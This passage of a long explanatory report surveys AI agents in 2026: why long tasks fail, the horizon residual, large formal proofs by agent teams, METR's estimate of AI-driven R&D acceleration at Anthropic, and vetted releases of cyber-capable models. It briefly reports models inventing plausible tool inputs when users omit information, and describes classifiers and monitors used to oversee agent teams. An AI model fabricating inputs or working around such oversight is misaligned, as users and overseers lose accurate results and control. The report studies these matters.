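| Chain, Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Chain, DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If each subtask succeeded 93% of the time and errors were independent, it would take about 34 subtasks for overall success to fall to 7%. The robot test had only three cubes, so something else must have made the longer tasks harder. One possible reason is that stacking cubes in the right order takes more planning than moving one. The models also had to write the whole plan in advance, so they couldn't see that a cube had fallen and pick it up again. The robot results are therefore better evidence about planning without feedback than about agents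 that check each result.

Mittal fitted different curves to the results and found that geometric decay, meaning a constant chance of error at each step, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The chain results don't fit that pattern well. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-link chains, so a constant chance of error predicts about 76% for 16 links, but the model completed only 13% of those. Across long runs in general, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Earlier mistakes may explain part of that fall, because an agent that has recorded a wrong balance can do the next sum correctly and still get the wrong total.

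Mittal tested whether long records cause the decline by giving models the same operations with the full history and with a shortened one, which kept the current state and only some of the recent history. Each doubling of the task's length cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by about 50% with the shortened one. When Mittal put all the operations into a single prompt, success started lower but declined at about the same rate as with the full history.

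Mittal concluded that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the failures. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because shortening the history also removed the models' own earlier reasoning, which may have hurt performance more than the shorter text helped. Zhao's results show that even slightly longer input can make the same steps harder, at least for small models.

### Running out of steps

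Some agents fail long tasks because the test stops them. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks for agents on the live web, based largely on volunteers' browsing histories. One task is to make a spreadsheet of exactly ten New York knee surgeons whose own profile pages mention a particular operation. The tasks have about six requirements on average, and an agent passes a task only if it meets all of them.

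Claude Opus 4.6 passed 44.5% of the tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. It hit the lower limit on 39% of tasks and the higher one on 14.5%. It met about the same number of requirements per step under both limits, so the growing record doesn't seem to have harmed its work much over this range.

The extra steps didn't help every model. On 76 of the hardest tasks, doubling the step limit raised Opus's success rate from about 10% to 65%. But the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B passed one task with 100 steps and no more with 200. It kept switching between browser tabs without making progress.

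None of these success rates describes the best agents of December 2026. Mittal tested the oldest models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku from 2024. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Anthropic has since followed Opus 4.6 with the Claude Fable models. The experiments are therefore more useful for understanding how agents fail than for estimating how long a task today's agents can manage.

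### The horizon residual

To separate ordinary error from the effects of earlier work, researchers need to know how well the same agent does on each part of a task by itself. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose dividing a task into stages that a program can check. The agent first attempts each stage from a prepared starting point at which all the earlier stages are complete. Multiplying its success rates gives an expected rate for the whole task. The agent then does the task from beginning to end, and researchers calculate

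horizon residual = ln(expected success rate / observed success rate)

A residual of zero means that the agent's success on the separate stages accounts for its result on the whole task. A positive residual means that the agent does worse than its results on the stages predict, and a negative one means that it does better.

An agent might have to reorganise a shop's database, update the program that uses it and then move the old records across.

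| Stage | Success from a prepared start | Success in the full run, if earlier stages passed | Contribution to the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganise the database | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Update the program | 85% | 80% | 0.06 |
| Move the records | 80% | 50% | 0.47 |
| Whole task | 61% (expected) | 36% (observed) | 0.53 |

In 100 full runs, the agent would pass the first stage in 90, the second in 72 and the third in 36, a failure rate of 64%. Ordinary error at each stage accounts for 39 of those 64 percentage points, leaving 25 unexplained. Most of the unexplained failures occur when the agent moves the records.

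The residual could have several causes. The agent may have left a subtle fault in the program, or its record may have become too crowded. Researchers could test these possibilities separately by repairing only the program or clearing only the record. The prepared starting point could also have made the stage easier by showing the agent how to divide up the job. Another equally reasonable division into stages might give a different residual, so Peng and colleagues recommend trying several divisions.

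ChainSWE gave agents several bugs to fix in sequence in the same program. Peng and colleagues report that the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the earlier repairs were correct, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own repairs. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same agents had fixed when starting from correct code. Some of those failures could be due to chance, since agents often pass a task once and fail it the next time, but the 22-point gap between the two rates is strong evidence that an agent's earlier work can make later work harder.

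Mistakes in the record of earlier steps can also make a model less accurate. Sinha and colleagues gave models records in the same format but with different numbers of errors, and compared them at the same step of a task. Models that saw more errors were less accurate from then on.

### The main kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues sorted failed runs into seven kinds, which are the first seven in the table. The last four come from Jang and colleagues' tests of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

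| Kind of failure | A real case |
|---|---|
| Misreading the state of the computer | An agent opened an address that led to an error page, then tried the same address twice more. |
| Not following the instructions | An agent had to answer with the single word "Canceled" but wrote a sentence. |
| Making a false assumption | An agent saw "126 records found" on a report and took it to be the number of reviews. |
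| Planning badly | An agent that had to display all customers opened the right page, then tried to export the list. |
| Forgetting | An agent added a detergent to a wish list, checked an order, then went looking for a detergent to add. |
| Building on an early mistake | An agent kept leaving the orders page to look at video games, even after finding the total it had to report, until it ran out of steps. |
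| Running out of memory | Email agents kept no track of how much they had stored, and saved large attachments until the mail server failed. |
| Researching without finishing | Opus 4.6 spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices for a birthday weekend and never wrote the trip summary. |
| Abandoning good progress | Opus 4.6 opened several pages about clinical trials, switched to writing a program to fetch the data, and left the final document empty. |
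| Getting stuck on one of many parts | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to plan a trip to 30 baseball stadiums, but never got past the early stages. |
| Stopping without acting | On four tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed and correct plan, then quit after a few steps at most. |

A single run can show several of these overlapping kinds of failure. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,100 runs and found that planning errors, forgetting and memory limits made up a substantial share of failures. The model's labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 40 runs. But labeling what went wrong doesn't establish why it happened. For example, an agent that skips a step may have planned badly or forgotten an instruction.

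Agents can also fail to use tools correctly. In 21% of Mittal's runs, the model wrote at least one reply that the scaffold could not read as an action, and this happened more often in longer runs. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study in which, when a user left out information that a tool needed, models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking for it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

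There is good evidence that raising the step limit helps when the agent is still making progress, as Opus was on Odysseys. But longer runs take more time and money. A 100-step run took Opus about half an hour and cost about $2.50. Before paying for longer runs, a sensible developer would check whether the failed ones were still making progress when they stopped.

Agents have planned better when separate software checked their work. On TravelPlanner, a test in which agents plan trips under many constraints, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. Albayaydh and colleagues report that stronger reasoning models raised this to about 10%, and that adding outside programs to check the plans raised it to about 65%. Such checking works best for requirements that a program can test, such as a budget, because a program would have more trouble judging whether a holiday would be restful.

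Agents also do better when later stages start from correct work, as both Zhao's restart and ChainSWE show. In those experiments the researchers already had the right answer, which customers normally don't. Customers can instead test the work at each stage and fix any faults before going on. Mittal recommends such checks but did not test them.

The evidence on shortening an agent's record is mixed. Summaries helped the agents that Sun and colleagues had trained to write them, but Mittal's cruder method made results worse. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Marathon, a test of very large programming jobs, in which none of the 71 runs that used compaction (shortening the record) passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compaction may not have caused the failures, because a struggling agent takes more steps and is more likely to fill its context window and need compaction.

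Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which more computation, whether spent on longer reasoning or on several attempts at each task, did not reliably improve results. The agents often couldn't tell which of their attempts had succeeded, so extra attempts are likely to be more useful when a separate test can identify a successful one.

Jang and colleagues suggest splitting tasks with many similar parts, such as the 30 stadiums, among subagents that each handle a few. They did not test this, and coordinating the subagents adds overhead.

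Wang and colleagues doubt that better models alone will solve these problems, but their experiments can't settle the question because they compared only two models of about the same age. The growth in METR's time horizons suggests that better models help a great deal. A better model can also benefit more from the other remedies, as when extra steps helped Opus but not Qwen3.5-9B.

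## What agents can do at the end of 2026

By late 2026, the best agents outscored people on OSWorld, the standard test of computer use from 2024. Teams of agents had also written computer-checked proofs of two famously difficult theorems. But at OpenAI, agents working alone completed fewer than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. Agents do best when a program can check their work, and people who study them disagree about how much we can infer from those successes about work that is harder to check.

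### Coding

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That was the highest score of any model, according to 凤凰网's *最强Fable 5.2震撼发布！费马大定理30小时形式化，全面碾压Opus 5.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch. The report also says that Fable 5.2 led in agentic programming and set a record of 81% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra had already scored higher on that test with OpenAI's own scaffold, so the record probably applies only to the default scaffold.

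SWE-bench, the main coding benchmark of 2023 and 2024, is now a poor way to compare such models. Its tasks come from public projects, and the human fixes were online before the benchmark existed. A model trained on web text may have been trained on those fixes, a problem called contamination, and it gets the same credit for reproducing a fix as for working it out. Agents have more room to improve on very large jobs, passing fewer than one run in ten on SWE-Marathon.

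Developers also test agents on their own companies' work, which is less likely to be in the training data. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude completed 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This result comes from one test program with a lot of room for improvement, so it doesn't mean Anthropic can train models 52 times as fast.

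OpenAI's results are more uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a model once it is trained. An agent's success rate can therefore vary widely between two kinds of technical work in one company. Each company chose its own tasks and its own meaning of "hard", so the contrast with Anthropic's 76% doesn't show that Claude is the better programmer.

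### Browsing and computer use

WebArena is a poor test of today's browsing agents because its tasks are short and its graders are lenient. Odysseys is more informative because it uses longer tasks on the live web. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, passed about three quarters of those tasks when it had enough steps.

By August 2026, the best agent had reached about 90% on the revised version of OSWorld, a test of computer use, compared with 72% for people on the original version. That leaves little room for improvement on the benchmark, and some of the remaining failures may come from faulty tasks. The people tested were students new to the software, so an experienced office worker would probably score higher than they did.

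The newest models still differ in how reliably they read screens. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was much more consistent on questions with images than Gemini 4 Neon or Claude Fable 5.2, though all three did well on a single try. Consistency matters more for an agent that must interpret hundreds of screenshots in one job.

### What programmers produce with agents

Good coding agents should help companies produce more software. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its products by mid-2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

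*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that quality held up, but developers usually reverse a change because it breaks something, and code can work while being clumsy or unnecessary. The order also makes the count harder to interpret, because developers with a target can split one change into two.

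Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the highest figure, programmers would be doing about 2.2 times as much coding per release as before (2.8 divided by 1.3).

Some of that extra code may have made each release better, but some may still be waiting for review or have gone into features that few people wanted. A team that writes code three times as fast still has to decide what to build, test it with customers and persuade people to use it. If coding took a third of the time needed for a release and the rest took as long as before, tripling coding speed would shorten the whole job by only 22%, allowing about 29% more releases in the same time. A gain of 30% is therefore compatible with agents that are very good at coding.

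### Proofs by teams of agents

Mathematics offers a clearer measure of what agents can finish, because a program can check every logical step of a proof once it has been formalized, meaning rewritten in a language such as Lean. Mathematicians had been working for years towards a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the theorem is 129 pages long.

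On 4 September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote it in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic describes the work as largely autonomous, but a researcher directed the dozens of agents involved, and they depended on software that people had designed for the purpose. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively.

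The solution was Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so an agent can find out which ones are ready to work on. The graph keeps track of the team's work, much as notes and summaries do for a single agent whose work has outgrown its context window. Each statement has its own file, so many agents can write at once without interfering with one another.

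In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described an attempt to repeat the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher steering the work.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me and a researcher | A shared database, one lead agent and 999 helpers |

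The people who set up the November run still did some of the planning. They gave the agents 60 statements to prove, each with a one-line description, and 59 of these were milestones on the way to the theorem. They also supplied the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the September team had already proved. The agents decided everything else, including how to divide the work. They used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record what they had finished, and software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining.

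This run used lemmas from September and a human proof that both teams followed, so 凤凰网 overstated the result when it called this the first time AI had proved the theorem independently. The number of agents, their tools and their starting material all changed between the two runs, so comparing them can't show how much Fable 5.2 had improved on the earlier model. The comparison does show that agents no longer needed a purpose-built platform to stay coordinated on a job of this size. At Fable 5.2's public price of $40 per million output tokens, the November run's output would cost about $80,000, excluding the cost of the text the agents read.

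When about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Martin's team therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine, without internet access. A classifier checked each command before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the actions afterwards.

Axiom Math, an AI company, worked on a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

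People had a larger part in this project than in either proof of Fermat's theorem. Axiom gave its agents an initial blueprint, a map of the proof that covered 139 papers and books and had 108 milestones. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) credits 31 people, eight of them for mathematical contributions. The team found a problem in a published argument for one of the component theorems and took a different route to avoid it. Finding and avoiding such a problem is stronger evidence of ability than translating a correct proof line by line, but the published account does not separate the agents' part in this from the mathematicians'.

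Both projects suited agents unusually well. People already knew that the theorem was true and roughly how to prove it, and the work divided into thousands of pieces. Lean rejected every faulty piece before others could build on it, so an agent's early mistakes could not spread as they do in a long programming job. But Lean cannot check whether the result is useful. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by seven mathematicians who support large-scale formalization, warns against formalizing everything as fast as possible. It argues that doing this badly would waste resources and probably cause lasting damage. The two Fermat proofs give some support to the worry about quality, since the first was seven times as long as the second.

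### Research that needs judgement

A researcher also has to choose which problem to work on and recognise a good answer, and no program can check either. METR included tasks of this kind in its November 2026 update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

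Agents may do better at coding and mathematics than at choosing research directions because developers can automatically reward a working program or a correct proof in reinforcement learning. They can't easily reward a good choice of research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and people may still disagree. When Epoch AI, a research group, looked for signs that AI progress had sped up, the three measures that showed an acceleration were also concentrated in programming and mathematics.

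METR's results give reason not to extrapolate from proofs to research in general, but they don't show that agents lack judgement altogether. METR's staff asked whether an evaluation would be useful to them, a demanding standard that many proposals from human researchers would also fail. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

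In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

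### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An agent without good judgement can still speed up research if people supply the judgement and the agent does the rest. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much this was happening at Anthropic. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, staffing, AI use and training compute (the processing power used to train models). METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

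METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

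Other reasonable analyses of the data put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single jump while progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic's internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. An outsider who follows only released products may therefore notice an acceleration late, or mistake it for one good model.

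METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one.

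According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the most important part of the argument. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

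Because of the redactions, the public can see only METR's conclusion, which draws on information the public lacks, and a benchmark index that supports it only loosely. The conclusion deserves some weight because METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration. But the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, as is the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check either for mistakes.

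In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

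A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety framework uses it as a threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

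*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

A model's overall capability depends on the compute used to train it and on how efficiently the developer's methods use that compute. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. If compute still adds one unit, doubling total progress from two units a year to four requires three units from better methods, so methods must improve three times as fast as before. If methods had contributed two thirds of earlier progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

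Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute doesn't change, tripling the rate requires nine times (3²) as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much labour, then raises the estimate to about ten times because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models.

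That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour has an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold improvement in methods needs only about 4.8 times the labour. Starting from METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would lower that multiple further. People are also poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

A tenfold speed-up would be hard to achieve with agents that need supervision. A researcher can work ten times as fast only if the tasks that still need a person take no more than a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. If choosing experiments and judging results used to take 20% of a researcher's week, and that work still takes just as long, the researcher can work at most five times as fast, even if agents do the rest instantly. Either Anthropic's researchers now get help with much of that judgement too, or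 the real speed-up is less than tenfold.

Cotra and Mowshowitz note that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads within a year to AI that improves itself without human researchers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. But the measured acceleration covers only one year, and mostly work with clear answers, so it is weak evidence for such a large conclusion.

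### The dispute over real work

OpenAI and Google have begun publishing how often agents succeed at work their own staff give them. On 18 November, OpenAI published a second post on the subject, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It covers how much researchers use agents, where they spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. Agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

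Naam compared these internal results, and similar ones in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, with what benchmarks would predict. Converted into METR's units, the same models' benchmark scores give 80% horizons of a little over six hours for both OpenAI and Google. Naam puts these at 33 times the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

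Naam also gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, but these compare the companies' agents with the most capable model of early September rather than with the models the agents were using. The lower ratios are the fairer test of whether benchmarks exaggerate what a given model can do, but a factor of 33 is still much too large to dismiss as noise.

The two kinds of horizon measure different things, however. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI estimates the time its researchers would need, and they presumably know the project. OpenAI's staff may also delegate impossible tasks, where the request is unclear or a necessary file is missing. METR tries to remove such tasks from its benchmark. Naam answers critics who raise the problem of impossible tasks, and others who think the benchmark index is the wrong measure or that Anthropic is far ahead.

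Impossible tasks can make an 80% horizon look much shorter. If 15% of tasks are impossible, agents must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If success falls as gradually with task length as METR measured in early 2026, this reduces a horizon of 6.6 hours to about 50 minutes. Familiarity with the project could explain some of the remaining difference.

The table shows how much these two explanations account for. The second column uses the 6.6-hour benchmark horizon and the slope of METR's early 2026 curve. The third column assumes, for illustration, that 15% of delegated tasks are impossible and that a newcomer would need three times as long as OpenAI's researchers.

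| Time the task takes a researcher | Success the benchmarks imply | After both adjustments | Success at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 98% | 81% | 80% |
| 2 to 4 hours | 87% | 65% | 46% |

These assumptions are enough to close the gap for short tasks. The difference in success rate is between 98% and 80%, which ordinary problems could produce, even though it sounds enormous as a ratio of hours. The assumptions explain only part of the gap for longer tasks. Some of the rest probably reflects the messiness of real projects, on which METR has also found that agents do worse. Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons are a bad guide to how long an agent can work unsupervised on real research, but "33 times" makes them sound like a worse guide than they are.

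People who trust the trend can accept all of this and still argue that the growth rate matters more than the level. A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. At METR's doubling times of 89 to 131 days, agents would close it in 15 to 22 months if their performance improved as fast on real work as on benchmarks. ErnestScribbler's check of the trend suggests that a constant exaggeration would delay the forecasts without overturning them.

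Naam disputes that condition. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far less from June to October than the roughly two to two and a half times that the benchmark trend would have predicted. If that continues, the gap will widen and forecasts based on METR's chart will be wrong by years. This is the most serious part of Naam's argument, because impossible tasks and familiarity could explain slower growth only if their effects increased over the period.

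Researchers may have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved. OpenAI said in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks. A three-hour task delegated in October may have been one that nobody would have trusted to an agent in June. If so, the success rate at each task length would rise more slowly than the agents' ability. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same, but that also means agents eventually solve nearly all of them, and the benchmark can no longer measure improvement.

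Four months of data from one company cannot settle the matter. OpenAI could help by giving its newest agents the tasks that its staff delegated in June and comparing the results. Anthropic could help more, because its models produced the acceleration that METR measured and it has published less than OpenAI about how well its agents do on internal work. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

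## Restricted and government-vetted releases, April to September 2026

An agent that can work through a large program without help can also search that program for security flaws and write code to exploit them. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore gave several models first to organisations that defend computer systems, not to their highest-paying subscribers. The US government became involved in June, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after releasing them. At the government's request, OpenAI began its next release with a short list of customers.

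| Model | First release in 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April: 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations | 9 June: Anthropic offered these users an upgrade to Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May: vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI expected to widen access as its vetting improved, but set no date |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June: the public | 12 June: Anthropic suspended access. 1 July: available again worldwide |
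| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June: users of Mythos Preview | 12 June: Anthropic suspended access. 26 June: the government approved its return to some US organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June: about 20 partners | 9 July: the public |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September: vetted defenders | 13 October: general availability on Google Cloud |

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

The case for restricting Mythos Preview began with test results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that over a few weeks the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them, and worked out how to exploit many, without human steering.

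Anthropic described three vulnerabilities that developers had since repaired. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. An attack like that is a multi-step task, because exploiting each flaw makes it possible to exploit the next. METR's tasks were already too short to measure the model's time horizon reliably.

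For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the full description. Once Anthropic releases a description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had it in April. The hash doesn't show whether the flaw is serious, so outsiders initially had to trust Anthropic about most of the thousands of flaws. Anthropic still had much firmer evidence of danger than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2.

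Anthropic also assumed that other developers would soon have models with the same skills, and that some of those developers might not be committed to using them safely. Defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws. But fixes take time, because someone has to write each one, test it and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Anthropic concluded that the people who maintain the most widely used software should have the model first.

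Anthropic chose 11 launch partners for Project Glasswing: the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and nine technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and maintainers of open-source programs could apply. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In its announcement, Anthropic described the kind of organisation it wanted, but not how it chose among those that qualified. By June, the project had grown to about 150 organisations, which had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot.

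Anthropic did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to eventually offer models of similar ability to everyone, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. As with its Chrome extension, Anthropic did not set a standard in advance for how well the safeguards had to work.

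Simon Willison, an independent developer who often criticizes AI companies' security claims, agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", according to Machine Herald (2026), which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI restricted one of its own models days later.

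The argument depends heavily on how long defenders have before others catch up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after the Glasswing announcement. By early May, security tests suggested that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was perhaps a month or two, which is enough time to repair some flaws but probably not thousands. However, the public version of GPT-5.5 refused many requests that would help an attacker, so its release didn't give everyone what Anthropic's partners had.

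### How trusted access works

Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing. To check that a security flaw has been fixed, a defender may need a program that exploits it, and an attacker could use the same program to break in. The request alone doesn't show who is asking. Trusted access schemes therefore vet users beforehand and let the model do more for those who pass.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people ask for such a program and 100 of them are attackers. Answering everyone would help all 100 attackers, while refusing everyone would leave 9,900 defenders without help. Vetting that kept out 99% of the attackers and half of the defenders would let the model help 4,950 defenders and one attacker. The excluded defenders would probably include many students, small organisations and people in countries where the developer can't easily check identities.

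On 7 May, OpenAI described three levels of access in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), with examples of responses at each level. In the first example, a user asks for a working exploit of a publicly known flaw. In the second, the user asks the model to try the exploit on a live website.

| Access level | Request for an exploit | Request to try it on a live site |
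|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, for everyone | Blocks the request, or offers a defensive tool instead | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Writes the exploit and a vulnerable program to test it on | Declines, and offers ways to check systems the user owns |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not shown | Prepares the attack and tries it on a local copy |

At the middle level, OpenAI makes its classifiers less strict for vetted users, so that they can analyse malicious software or check repairs. It still blocks requests to steal passwords, hide from a system's owner or break into someone else's computers. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a restricted version trained mainly to be more permissive than the public GPT-5.5. It is meant for jobs such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. OpenAI did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5 and didn't expect it to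 score higher on every test.

Anthropic later made a similar division with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Permission depended on the user's field of work. Glasswing partners would get the model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and selected biologists would get it without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

Vetting shows who holds an account, but not who is using it at a given moment or whether they have permission to attack the website they name. Someone could steal a defender's login, or an employee of a vetted company could misuse the company's access. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use logins that resist phishing. It also monitored for misuse. It said wider access would require more confidence about who users were, which systems they were targeting and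 whether they were authorised to target them.

### The June executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that gave the government a role in these early stages. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing.

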